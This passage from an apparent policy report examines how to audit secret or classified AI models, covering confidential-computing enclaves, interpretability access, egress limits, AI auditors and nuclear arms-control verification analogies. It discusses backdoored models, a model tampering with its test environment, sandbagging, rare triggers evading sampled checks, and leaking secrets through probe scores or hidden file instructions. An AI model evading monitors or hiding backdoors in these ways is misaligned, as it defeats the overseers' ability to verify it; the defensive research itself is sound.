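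The pilot was a black-box test with better secrecy. It tested only the model's answers, and nobody trained a probe, recorded activations or steered the model. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the outputs themselves, which suggests that whole answers left the enclave and not just a score. An audit of a classified model could not release that much.

Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, disclose what was missing. AVERI could not inspect all of the code or check it against the approved list, a limit it knew about and accepted, because rebuilding Gemini from open-source components would have been too much work. Google publishes the expected fingerprints and the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders cannot reproduce the builds because each one needs private signing keys. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation.

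All of these gaps favour Google. AVERI wanted to keep its prompts from Google, but had to rely on Google for the uninspected model code, the operating system, the attestation and the cloud. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. The technical details support only the weaker claim that Google was unlikely to see them unless it cheated. That level of protection is enough to keep test questions from accidentally entering training data, which was the pilot's main purpose, but it would not be enough for an auditor who suspected the developer of hiding a backdoor.

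Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its own weights or test environment, the enclave's fingerprint would no longer match and the run would stop at once. This seems too hopeful. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that attestation does not automatically cover everything that runs later. Catching a model that changed its environment mid-test would take separate monitoring.

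### Access to activations, steering and gradients

Interpretability work conflicts with one of the enclave's basic protections. Reading or changing activations during a run is much like debugging a program, which an enclave is designed to prevent. Auditors cannot attach their tools from outside, so the tools have to be part of the software that both sides approve and the chip measures.

Alejandro Tlaie worked on this problem at Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, before moving to OpenMined in September 2026. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines how outsiders could securely evaluate a model's internals. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, follows with a design that puts a standard interface between the auditors and the model. Auditors can use the interface to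 request useful signals but never the raw weights. A second component controls what leaves the enclave, which limits how much of the model anyone could extract.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes an interface that would handle four kinds of request. Auditors could record activations, steer the model, see which "experts" it used, and compute gradients for the input. Experts are specialised parts of a model, and many large models send each token through only a few of them. Input gradients show how a small change to the prompt would change a score, and they are much smaller than gradients for the weights.

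An auditor who suspected a hidden loyalty could, for example, send 500 labelled conversations into the enclave, record the model's activations at one layer, and train a probe on them there. The auditor could then run the probe on new conversations and receive only the scores. If some scores looked odd, the auditor might next ask to steer the model along the probe's direction and see whether its answers changed. A reviewer would have to decide whether those answers could leave the enclave.

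According to the ICML paper, the enclave hardware is ready for production use, but the interface still needs building and testing. The paper describes three ways to deploy the system, which distribute trust differently, and recommends a small pilot facility. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme for an event held in Brussels in November, also lists a proposal for a European pilot. Officials from the European Union's AI Office were due to join the discussion.

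### What the GLM-5.1 trial measured

Pour Demain has tested part of the design on GLM-5.1, a freely downloadable Chinese model with about 744 billion weights. The test used eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and vllm-lens, an interpretability tool from the UK AI Security Institute. The enclave software came from Tinfoil, the company behind McCann-Sayles and Verma's account. With the tool attached, the model took about 33% longer inside the enclave than outside. In ordinary use, it took about 7% longer.

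The difference comes from the traffic between the main processor and the GPUs. To produce one token, the main processor sends the GPU hundreds of instructions, and in an enclave each one incurs a small delay at the encrypted link. Normally the software avoids most of this delay by recording the sequence once and replaying it on the GPU with a single instruction per token. But vllm-lens runs a short piece of code at each layer to copy out the activations, and a replayed recording would skip that code, so the software has to send every instruction separately and incur the delay hundreds of times per token.

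McCann-Sayles and Verma also report timings, apparently from a different model, that separate the tool's effect from the effect of running step by step.

| How the model ran | Time outside the enclave | Time inside | Extra time | Extra time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally, with a recorded sequence | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Step by step, without vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | – |
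| Step by step, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Running the model step by step accounts for nearly all of the extra slowdown in the enclave, and the tool itself adds only a few percentage points. Those percentages leave out a larger slowdown that occurs even outside the enclave, where the model ran about 3.5 times slower with the tool than in normal use. Inside the enclave with the tool, it took 4.9 times as long as a normal run outside. An audit team short of computing time would therefore gain more by improving the tool first. One possible fix is to run only the layers under study step by step and replay a recording for the rest.

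Newer hardware may make the problem worse. Verma and Drean found that on Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, sending one instruction took 3.5 times as long inside an enclave as outside (26 microseconds versus 7.4), compared with about twice as long on the older chips. For ordinary use on Blackwell, the extra delay per token ranged from about 1%, with software adapted to enclaves, to more than 100%, with unadapted software and few simultaneous users. An audit can send many prompts at once, which should keep its delay below the top of that range. Trask and colleagues' figure of under 5% comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, and they do not report measuring it in the Gemini pilot.

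The enclave also slows fine-tuning. When Verma and Drean fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on eight Blackwell GPUs, it cut the speed by 21%, or by 30% when they trained only a small add-on to the weights. At those rates, a three-day job would take about four days, which most audits could accommodate.

The GLM-5.1 trial had no secret weights to protect. Pour Demain also demonstrated its access controls, but apparently without anyone trying to defeat them. McCann-Sayles and Verma do not describe a search for hidden faults. In a more demanding trial, the organizers would plant a flaw in the model, then ask one team to find it through the interface and another to smuggle out as much of the model as it could.

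### Setting an egress budget

A developer will want the egress limit to be as tight as possible, and auditors will want room to investigate. A model the size of Llama 3.3 70B produces about 1.3 MB of activations per token (80 layers × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes). A recording of the activations for five million tokens, roughly 10,000 pages of text, would take up about 6.6 TB. That is about 50 times the size of the model, and the recording could reveal both the weights and the text.

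Suppose the auditors train a probe inside the enclave and take away one score for each of 200 test conversations. At one byte per score, they leave with 200 bytes.

| What leaves the enclave | Size |
|---|---|
| Activations at all 80 layers, for five million tokens | 6.6 TB |
| Activations at one layer, for the same tokens | 82 GB |
| A one-byte probe score for every token | 5 MB |
| One activation vector | 16 KB |
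| A one-byte score for each of 200 conversations | 200 bytes |
| Pass or fail for each of the 200 | 25 bytes |
| The number that failed | 1 byte |

A limit of 200 bytes per audit keeps the weights extremely safe, since a thief would need 650 million audits to extract a 130 GB model. Even a limit of 200 MB, a million times larger, would release less than 0.2% of the model per audit. A developer could therefore set a fairly generous limit, perhaps releasing a score for every token so that auditors can see which words trigger the probe.

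Classified data need a much tighter limit, because a secret can be very short. A password, a submarine's position or a sentence of about 30 words fits into 200 bytes. If the auditors' code could read a classified file, it could encode a sentence in the scores, one letter at a time, and the numbers might look like ordinary results. The agency could release only the number of failures, but then the auditors would not know which conversations had failed. It would be better to fix the probe before the run and apply the same formula to every conversation, so that the code cannot set the scores arbitrarily.

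The budget also has to cover the whole audit. Each probe score gives one equation about an activation vector with 8,192 unknowns, so someone who ran thousands of different probes on the same sentence could work out most of the vector, allowing for rounding. At 200 scores a day, collecting 8,192 would take 41 days. The filter should therefore count how many different probes the auditors apply to each text, without resetting the count each day.

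In Trask and colleagues' design, software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk, and the keys exist only in the enclave's memory. Auditors could store several terabytes of activations this way, but they couldn't read them after the enclave shut down. To be able to follow up an odd result, they should look at the first scores before anyone switches the enclave off, or set aside enough time to run the tests again.

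### Public registries and AI auditors

*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses enclaves to help users check that the model they are talking to has passed an audit. The developer and the auditors load the model, the test code and the test data into an enclave, which runs the benchmark and signs the result. The signed result goes into a public registry. The developer keeps the weights private, and the auditors share their tests only with a regulator. A prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves produced the expected benchmark results.

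This design is simpler to secure than Pour Demain's because a fixed benchmark needs to release only a few numbers, but it doesn't let auditors investigate a hunch. Its registry would still be useful on a classified network, which could block any model whose fingerprint did not match an audited version, so a supplier could not change the weights unnoticed. That would partly address the judges' concern in the Anthropic case about later versions of Claude. A version with rounded weights would need its own registry entry.

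*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes replacing the human auditor with an open-source language model that runs inside the enclave and carries out commands both parties have agreed on. If the auditing model could release only a verdict, it could read the weights and the classified prompts without any person seeing them or its detailed findings. This might ease the shortage of cleared auditors, at least for routine checks on updates.

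An article in Lawfare argues for automated inspectors because all parties can check every byte of computer code but cannot check a person as thoroughly. This argument is convincing for a short program that adds up scores, but much less so for a language model, whose behaviour depends on weights that nobody can read like code. Attestation would prove which AI auditor had run, but that auditor might have a backdoor or be misled by something the audited model wrote.

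A pass/fail verdict alone also doesn't show how thoroughly the auditor looked. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and an AI auditor matches AuditBench's best success rate of 58% with no false alarms. It would clear all 900 sound models and 42 of the faulty ones, so a model that passed would still have a 4.5% chance of being faulty, down from 10%. That reduction is useful, but it is a poor basis for trusting a weapons system. A human reviewer with the right clearance should at least be able to read the AI auditor's working notes.

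One reader of *Auditor in a box* objected that it would be too easy to tamper with the data before the AI auditor received them. The same objection applies to every audit in an enclave. Attestation shows which software is running and can confirm the fingerprint of the weights, but it can't show that the military is using the weights that were audited. McCann-Sayles and Verma say one benefit for auditors is knowing that they are testing the correct weights, but this is true only if the auditors also have a reliable fingerprint from the machine where the model is deployed.

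### Whom the parties still have to trust

Enclaves transfer much of the trust from the machine's operator to the chip maker. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider and a chip maker would have to collude to break the guarantees, and that users can reasonably consider this unlikely. That may be a fair assumption for a company protecting a benchmark, but a government may be able to compel a chip maker to help. ANSSI notes that the guarantees assume an honest manufacturer and don't cover anyone with great power to coerce suppliers. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so a British evaluator could not count on their chips to hide its tests from the US government.

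Chip makers don't require their enclaves to withstand physical attacks, so it matters who hosts the machine. If the agency hosts it, the developer has to trust the agency. If the developer hosts it, the agency can't send in classified data unless the developer has an accredited facility, and even then it has to trust the developer's staff. A federally funded research centre might be the least bad host, since it has no model to sell or deploy.

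Security reviews have repeatedly found flaws in enclaves, and ANSSI writes that attackers and researchers have "regularly circumvented" their protections over the past ten years. ANSSI still considers enclaves a useful extra defence, provided users install fixes promptly and use attestation to check that the fixes are in place.

In practice, when ANSSI published its paper in October 2025, no commercial cloud let customers verify the full chain of software in an enclave that protects a whole virtual machine, the type used in the Gemini pilot. Experts who controlled their own hardware could do it. An agency with its own machines would therefore be better placed than AVERI was, but its isolated network could not contact an outside verification service. Staff would have to import the chip makers' certificates and lists of revoked certificates, and keep both up to date.

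### Whether governments accept enclaves for classified material

No government appears to have publicly accepted a hardware enclave as the barrier between two classified compartments, or between classified material and people without clearance. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, has given one of the clearest official opinions on the technology. It advises organisations that consider the host hostile not to rely on enclaves, but to use dedicated hardware in a controlled place, with the enclave as an additional layer. This advice is about sensitive computing in general and does not set rules for classified systems, but it would be odd to apply a looser standard to state secrets.

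Certification is another obstacle. Governments often require security products to be independently evaluated under an international scheme called Common Criteria. ANSSI reported that none of the main enclave platforms had been evaluated this way, and that the scheme had no standard set of requirements for this kind of remote computing. Germany's information security office, BSI, approves only an exact version of a product for classified use, and a changed version needs a new evaluation, though usually only of the changed parts. But ANSSI advises installing fixes as soon as they appear, so an agency might have to choose between an approved enclave with a known flaw and a repaired one still awaiting approval.

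The US National Security Agency lets agencies protect classified information with commercial products if they follow its approved designs. Each agency must register its system and have it accredited. The established designs cover uses such as wireless networks and stored data, and none appears to use enclaves to separate compartments. Classified programmes may have their own unpublished rules.

American officials are studying the idea. In March 2026 CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations that keep models, data or tests confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security as one possible reason for this confidentiality. The research will inform voluntary standards and recommendations. The announcement does not mention classified networks.

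Until that changes, an agency should treat an enclave as one layer inside a secure facility. It would keep the machine in an accredited room, use separate hardware for each compartment, and let only people cleared for the data touch the machine. The enclave could still keep the weights from the auditors and the tests from the developer's staff. It could also encrypt the log of what the auditors ran so that only a neutral security office could read it. A cleared reviewer would still have to check every result before it left the building.

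Rival governments would need another approach, because they may not have a chip maker that both trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* starts from that assumption and proposes using network taps to capture evidence of what a computer did. A published fingerprint of the evidence, called a commitment, would expose any later substitution. The parties would then examine random samples of the evidence in isolated rooms. Simple devices that each side could build and check for itself would control what information left the rooms.

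## Lessons from arms control: measuring without seeing

Since the 1990s, arms control experts have worked on a problem similar to auditing a secret AI model. A country presents a sealed container and declares that it holds a nuclear warhead due for dismantling. Inspectors have to confirm this without learning the warhead's design. If they trusted the declaration, the country could fill the container with scrap metal and keep the warhead.

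Existing treaties mostly avoid the problem. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) explains that American and Russian inspectors could verify limits on deployed strategic weapons by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. Stored warheads can't be counted this way, so a treaty limiting them would need some way to measure the warheads themselves. The host country can't show a warhead's design to inspectors from most countries, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire the bomb.

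The measurement is routine. Plutonium emits gamma rays at known energies that identify its isotopes, and the neutrons it emits indicate its mass. But the exact isotopic mix and mass of a warhead's plutonium can be classified, so the inspectors may not be allowed to see the detector's readings.

### Information barriers

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed result. Typically, the detectors and a small computer sit inside a shielded box whose only output is a green or red light. Before relying on the box, the host needs to know that it leaks no secrets (certification), and the inspectors need to know that the lights reflect a genuine measurement (authentication).

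The two checks conflict. To authenticate the box, inspectors would like to watch the raw data, run their own diagnostics and take the box home afterwards to dismantle it. The host can't allow any of that once the box has measured something classified. So the box usually stays with the host before an inspection, which gives the host chances to tamper with it.

Letting the inspectors supply the box doesn't solve the problem, because the inspected country then has to trust it. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes what would have happened if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had supplied equipment to the United States and Russia. Each country would have examined it by undisclosed methods, and might have rejected it without giving a reason or never returned it. If the equipment passed, the IAEA would have had to make sure that nobody had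 altered it during the examination.

Inspectors can use the box for two kinds of check. An attribute check tests whether an agreed property passes a threshold, such as whether the container holds more than 2 kg of plutonium. A template check compares the item with a trusted reference item to see whether the two are substantially identical. Attribute checks are easier to negotiate because they need no classified reference item. But Glaser and colleagues point out that once the two sides fix the thresholds, the host knows which kinds of cheating will go undetected. A host with 4 kg of plutonium in a warhead could remove 1.9 kg and still pass a 2 kg test.

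### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA ran the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the IAEA to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons permanently, even while it was in classified form. Their attribute check tested whether plutonium was present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1 (as in weapons-grade material), and whether the mass was above an agreed threshold.

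*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design of the measuring system, called the AVNG. Its computers had no hard drives. The software was stored in read-only memory, and classified readings were held only in memory that lost its contents without power. If anyone opened the system during a classified measurement, a separate "security watchdog" cut the power.

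American laboratories built two early prototypes of such a system. The prototypes developed intermittent faults in secure mode but not in open mode. Secure mode showed no diagnostic information, so the engineers spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, with a one-way link to reassure inspectors that the host was not interfering.

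Russian engineers at Sarov, a nuclear weapons laboratory, later built the AVNG and demonstrated it to American observers in June 2009. The system had two computers. One controlled the equipment and could detect from grooves in the container whether the contents were unclassified. The other took the measurements and received no information from the first, so it had to treat every item alike. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* that the observers could therefore study the full readings for an unclassified item and expect the same behaviour in secure mode.

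The observers sat in a conference room at the site, away from the measurements. They followed the morning's work by telephone and watched a video of it in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to smile and wave at particular moments, and each day they handed over an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, to appear in the video. They also chose which plutonium source the operators would measure next.

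Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that every measurement produced the correct lights. A 3.5 kg source with a ratio of 0.07 passed all three tests. The operators also measured 1 kg sources with ratios of 0.07 and 0.25, and a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. They then filled in the groove on one container so that the system would treat it as classified, and measured it again with only the lights showing. When they opened doors or cut the power mid-run, the system shut down as designed.

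This was a good test of clear cases, but a dishonest host would look for ways to cheat on borderline items. The test sources included a 2 kg source with a ratio of 0.10, exactly on both thresholds. The day-by-day account does not list a measurement of it.

By then the initiative had been over for seven years. In 2002 the American and Russian governments declared its work complete and left any agreement to later talks with the IAEA, which never took place. Mayhew blames lost political will more than any technical obstacle. The parties had also not agreed on the cost, which one unofficial estimate put at $10 million a year, or on how to make the removal of plutonium irreversible. In VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar report from a Vienna research centre, Thomas Shea, who had run the IAEA's side, named authentication as an unresolved problem.

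### The UK–Norway Initiative

In 2007 Britain and Norway began the first joint research on this subject between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. Norwegian institutes and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment designed a portable, battery-powered information barrier from ordinary electronic parts. It checked only whether the plutonium in a sample was weapons-grade.

Norway and the United Kingdom report in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) that the team tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, with European nuclear inspectors watching. The team then improved the device's accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standards. It also wrote the software in both a high-level language and low-level code close to what the processor runs, to see which version would be easier to authenticate. The two governments call the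 result a research tool. They had tested it on samples of known composition and were still working out how to interpret a green light from an item of unknown composition.

The initiative also rehearsed inspections. Its working paper, United Kingdom-Norway Initiative (2010), covers an exercise in Norway in June 2009. A more demanding one followed at a British weapons site in December 2010. There, Norwegians played inspectors from "Luvania" visiting nuclear-armed "Torland". The hosts, under orders to put security first, withheld the building plans, would not discuss how the warhead containers were made and described the facility in ambiguous terms. Fire and explosives rules cut into the inspectors' time. The inspectors left without understanding how the building fitted into the dismantling process, and could not judge whether the hosts could fool a radiation detector there.

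A model auditor could easily end up in the same position. If the agency provides a copy of the weights but won't describe the standing instructions, filters and software around the model, the auditor might measure the copy perfectly and still not know whether the analysts' system behaves the same way. Norway and the United Kingdom recommend agreeing on procedures and definitions well before a visit, because a host that has to improvise will restrict everything.

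### Detectors that start with the answer

Another approach avoids recording the secret. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston adapted the idea to physical objects, first in simulations with electronic counters that started from secret random values. Because the other side could tamper with or eavesdrop on electronics, they then switched to bubble detectors, in which neutrons leave visible bubbles.

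Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* describes the procedure. A beam of neutrons passes through the item and strikes an array of bubble detectors behind it. Dense parts of the item block more neutrons, so the bubble counts would normally form a picture of its interior. To prevent this, the host secretly puts bubbles into each detector beforehand. If *N*max is the count with nothing in the beam and *N*exp is the count the host expects behind a genuine warhead, the preload is *N*max − *N*exp. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to *N*max, the same count as with nothing in the beam.

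A dishonest host could adjust the preloads to suit a fake. The host must therefore supply detectors in matching pairs, and the inspector chooses which detector in each pair to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the item under test. In the invented example below, *N*max is 1,000, a genuine warhead lets through 600 counts at one position, and a fake made of less dense metal lets through 650.

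| Situation | Count on the reference | Count on the test item |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine item, both preloads 400 | 400 + 600 = 1,000 | 400 + 600 = 1,000 |
| Fake item, both preloads 400 | 400 + 600 = 1,000 | 400 + 650 = 1,050 |
| Fake item, preloads 400 and 350, used as the host hoped | 400 + 600 = 1,000 | 350 + 650 = 1,000 |
| Fake item, same preloads, swapped by the inspector | 350 + 600 = 950 | 400 + 650 = 1,050 |

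If the inspector assigns whole arrays by a coin toss, the host's trick works half the time in one round and about 3% of the time over five independent rounds. Slides by Glaser (2015) list the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

Random noise could still leak the secret. Neutron counts vary from run to run, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average. If the host preloaded exactly 400 bubbles every time, only the 600 real counts would vary, and the total would have a standard deviation of about 24. An inspector who saw 24 instead of the 32 normal for a count of 1,000 could work out that the item had let through about 600. The host therefore has to vary the preload randomly too, so that the total varies as much as an ordinary count of 1,000.

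One detector gives weak evidence, since a difference of 50 is only about one and a half times the usual spread. In simulations with a test object from the British weapons programme, Glaser and colleagues replaced its tungsten rings with lead. They set the test so that 5% of valid items would fail and need retesting. With 60 to 65 detectors, the best statistical test missed the fake less than 1% of the time. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the version published in *Nature*, also relied on simulations.

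The host's secrets are safe only if the items match. When they differ, the inspector can learn something about the difference from the pattern of errors, so a host that cheats or makes a mistake can give away design information. The preloads are as sensitive as the warhead, because anyone who reads them can subtract them from *N*max and recover the picture.

### Laboratory tests and the reference warhead

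Philippe, Goldston and colleagues carried out the procedure with real neutrons and bubble detectors in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Philippe told Physics World that it was the first experimental demonstration of a physical zero-knowledge proof. According to Popular Science's *How To Detect Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Their Secrets*, the team tested arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes, and the method distinguished the "true" arrangement from several false ones. The cubes were very different from a warhead, although the physics is the same.

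A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a different method that also needs no secret electronics. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) proposed physically scrambling the measurement before it reached any detector. A later version uses slow neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at characteristic energies. The host places a filter of secret composition in the beam along with the item, so the inspector measures only the two combined. If the total came to 6 kg of plutonium, the inspector would learn little except that the item held no more than 6 kg.

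Simulations in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* suggested that a measurement could take less than a second. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* later reported an experiment comparing two objects, and calculated that a filter containing 1–2 kg of weapons-grade plutonium would prevent the inspector from inferring anything useful.

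*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* addresses trust in the detectors. The inspector makes bubble detectors with a random internal structure and records how each one scatters laser light. The host may pick some at random and destroy them to check for anything hidden inside. After the inspection, the inspector would recheck the laser patterns to see whether the host had swapped any of the rest. This eases the conflict between certification and authentication, because each side can test the detectors without having to trust the other.

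All these template checks need a reference warhead that the inspectors believe is genuine. If the host supplies a fake reference and matching fakes, every comparison succeeds. Experts at a UK–Norway workshop called this the initialization problem. Glaser and colleagues propose that inspectors choose the reference at random from a deployed missile and guard it until it reaches the test site. They make the reasonable assumption that a country does not arm its missiles with fakes. Confidence in the reference then depends on seals, escorts and paperwork, which provide less certainty than the neutron measurements.

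No treaty has yet adopted any of these methods for warheads. Researchers still lack an optimal protocol after decades of work, according to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, a 2023 paper on an attempt to add neural networks. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a recent workshop where participants practised verifying warheads in a tabletop exercise.

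### Chemical inspections and blinded instruments

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, includes rules for inspecting sites that hold secrets. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, and the host responds with "managed access". The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, and it may ask the inspectors to pick a sample of buildings instead of entering them all. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern some other way. No member requested a challenge inspection, the most intrusive kind, in the convention's first 25 years, so the procedure has been tried only in exercises.

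The host may also limit sample analysis to chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products. Inspectors use an instrument that separates a sample into its components and breaks each one into fragments, whose masses form a recognisable pattern. In blinded mode, the software compares these patterns with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches, so a company's secret solvent would not appear in the report.

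A blinded instrument can detect only what someone has listed. Novichok nerve agents were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, so an instrument that reported only listed chemicals would have missed it. The treaty's members did not agree to add that family of chemicals until 2019.

### Agreed probes and model fingerprints

In a model audit, an agreed probe could serve as an attribute check. Suppose Britain wants evidence that a classified American model does not deceive its users. The two governments could agree on a deception probe, 1,000 test prompts and a rule that no more than 20 answers may score above 0.8. A program inside the secure facility would run the test and show a green or red light.

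This check would have the usual weakness of thresholds. The Americans would know that a model with 20 deceptive answers passes, and the developer could train the model until the probe no longer reacted. Agreeing on a hundred probes in advance and drawing five by lot on the day would help, because a cheating developer would have to evade most of the hundred.

The British could authenticate the program with a procedure based on the AVNG's two modes. American staff would first run it on an open model with a planted flaw and on a clean one, with every intermediate number displayed. They would then run it on the classified model with only the light showing. As at Sarov, the measuring program should get no signal about which kind of model it is testing. Software has an advantage over a box of detectors because each side can keep an exact copy and examine it for as long as it likes, but the computer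 that runs the program is harder to check.

Blinded analysis could help with sparse autoencoders, whose feature labels can reveal the classified text they are based on. The auditors could write a list of acceptable labels from public text beforehand, such as "deceiving the user" or "favouring a named politician", and have the software report only features that match. This would keep a feature about a faulty sonar hidden, but the auditors would also miss any sabotage they had not thought to list.

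A template check is much simpler for models than for warheads. The auditors examine one copy of the model thoroughly, take a digital fingerprint of its file, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the copy in use. Because copies of a file are identical, the comparison needs neither a neutron beam nor a tolerance for the slight differences between warheads of the same type. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights, but each version of the model with rounded weights needs its own fingerprint.

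The initialization problem remains. If the auditors missed a backdoor in the copy they examined, every matching copy has the same backdoor. They also need to know that they examined the right model. Just as arms inspectors could choose the reference from a deployed missile, auditors could copy the weights from a server that analysts are using, on a day the auditors choose.

### Where the comparison fails

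The agency might try to copy the preloaded detectors in software as well. It could run the same prompts through the audited model and the model in use, add the same secret random numbers to both sets of activations, and give the auditors the two scrambled sets. Subtracting one set from the other would cancel the random numbers and leave zeros if the models matched.

However, the agency could run the audited model twice and never run the one that analysts use. A neutron reading is tied to the object being tested because the beam has to pass through it. Numbers from the host's computer are not tied to the analysts' model in this way. Attestation can provide that link, but only for people who trust the chip maker.

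Models are also hard to keep track of. A warhead is heavy and scarce, and inspectors can put it in a container with a seal that shows tampering. A 130-gigabyte model can be copied over a fast network link (100 gigabits per second) in about ten seconds, and operators can just as quickly load a small add-on that changes its behaviour. A seal on a server would not reveal a second copy elsewhere. An audit result can therefore apply only to a particular file, and only while something keeps checking that this file is the one in use.

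Interpretability measurements are also less reliable than radiation measurements. Plutonium-239 emits the same gamma rays everywhere, but training can change the signals that a probe reads in a model. A deception probe built for one model may not work on another, and probes raised false alarms in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game. The AVNG team could test its system on plutonium with a certified mass and composition. The nearest equivalent for auditors is a model with a planted flaw, and planted flaws are often easier to find than natural ones.

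Arms inspectors start with a declaration to confirm, such as a country's claim that a container holds weapons-grade plutonium, and choose an instrument that can test it. Auditors of AI models often start with only a suspicion that something is wrong, and choose each new test after seeing an odd result from the last. An information barrier that shows only one agreed light would hide those results and stop the investigation after the first test.

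The parties' interests also differ from those in arms control, where the host may be cheating and the inspectors can never see the warhead. An agency that fears a backdoor in its model wants the auditors to find it, and can clear some of them to see everything. Arms control methods therefore look most useful after a cleared team has finished an open-ended search. The team could turn its findings into fixed probes and a fingerprint, which people who may not see the model, such as allied inspectors, could use to recheck it behind an information barrier.

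### Agreements between states that distrust each other

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want to check the other's data centres without letting the other's inspectors copy its models. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes one way to do this. The system is meant to check compliance with rules such as running only approved models, banning certain uses and keeping models' written reasoning readable by humans. Cankaya presents the design as a current best guess and invites experts to find its faults.

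Cankaya concludes from nuclear arms control that rivals should stop trying to build a chip they both trust. The draft quotes a review of that field which found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". A manufacturer can even hide a malicious change in the chemical treatment of the silicon, where an electron microscope would probably miss it. Each country would therefore use its own computers, and they would share only simple parts that both can inspect, such as glass splitters that send the same light signal down two fibres.

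Suppose China is checking an American data centre. Devices on the network cables turn all the traffic into digital fingerprints and send only the fingerprints to China. The Americans keep the traffic. Later, China picks some fingerprints at random. The Americans must feed the matching traffic into an isolated room in the same data centre, where at least three computers (one trusted by each country and one by a third party) rerun the model and compare results. The room releases a verdict only if all the computers agree, and both countries see the same signal leave.

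The heavy computing can run on chips that nobody trusts. A small, simple computer gives such a chip the model and the prompt but withholds the answer that the Americans claim the model gave. The chip can't fake a match to an answer it has never received, so in practice it has to do the calculation. Interpretability auditors could use the same method when they borrow a large machine to recompute activations.

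Random checks make the system affordable. If a fraction *p* of the computations break the rules, *n* random checks catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 checks, China would have a 95% chance of catching at least one violation if 1% of the computations broke the rules, however large the data centre. If only 0.1% did, it would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. Cankaya argues that this is enough to deter a country that wants to cheat in secret, because it could lose the whole agreement if a single violation were discovered.

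Sampling works poorly against a backdoor. By the same formula, if a trigger appears in one request in a million, 3,000 checks have about a 0.3% chance of including it. Even if a check included the trigger, rerunning the request would not expose the backdoor, because an approved model with a backdoor would give the same bad answer both times. Something would have to recognise the answer as bad. Cankaya lists backdoor detection as an open research question, and an approved list of models would be no more reliable than the audits used to compile it.

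If the computers disagreed, the cause might be cheating, a software error or a stray cosmic ray, and a country caught cheating would blame the equipment. A computer rigged to disagree could also leak one bit of information each time it blocked the verdict. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate and how to investigate them, but leaves the details to negotiators.

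The draft also discusses using language models as inspectors. One system it cites, Agentic Witnessing, has a language model read private files and answer each question with "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error". With four possible answers, each answer carries at most two bits, so 500 questions could release no more than 125 bytes. Auditors using such an inspector could choose each question based on the last answer, which a fixed probe doesn't allow. But the inspector relies on hardware enclaves, which Cankaya's design avoids, and instructions hidden in the files could mislead it.

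## Lessons from the assurance of secret and sensitive software

Arms inspectors have mostly tried out their methods in laboratories and exercises. Examiners of secret and sensitive software have a longer working record, because governments have had to decide since the 1980s whether to trust operating systems, telephone networks and weapons that few outsiders can inspect. These examiners usually had more trouble keeping up with changing products, and sometimes maintaining their funding, than protecting secrets.

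### The Orange Book and Common Criteria

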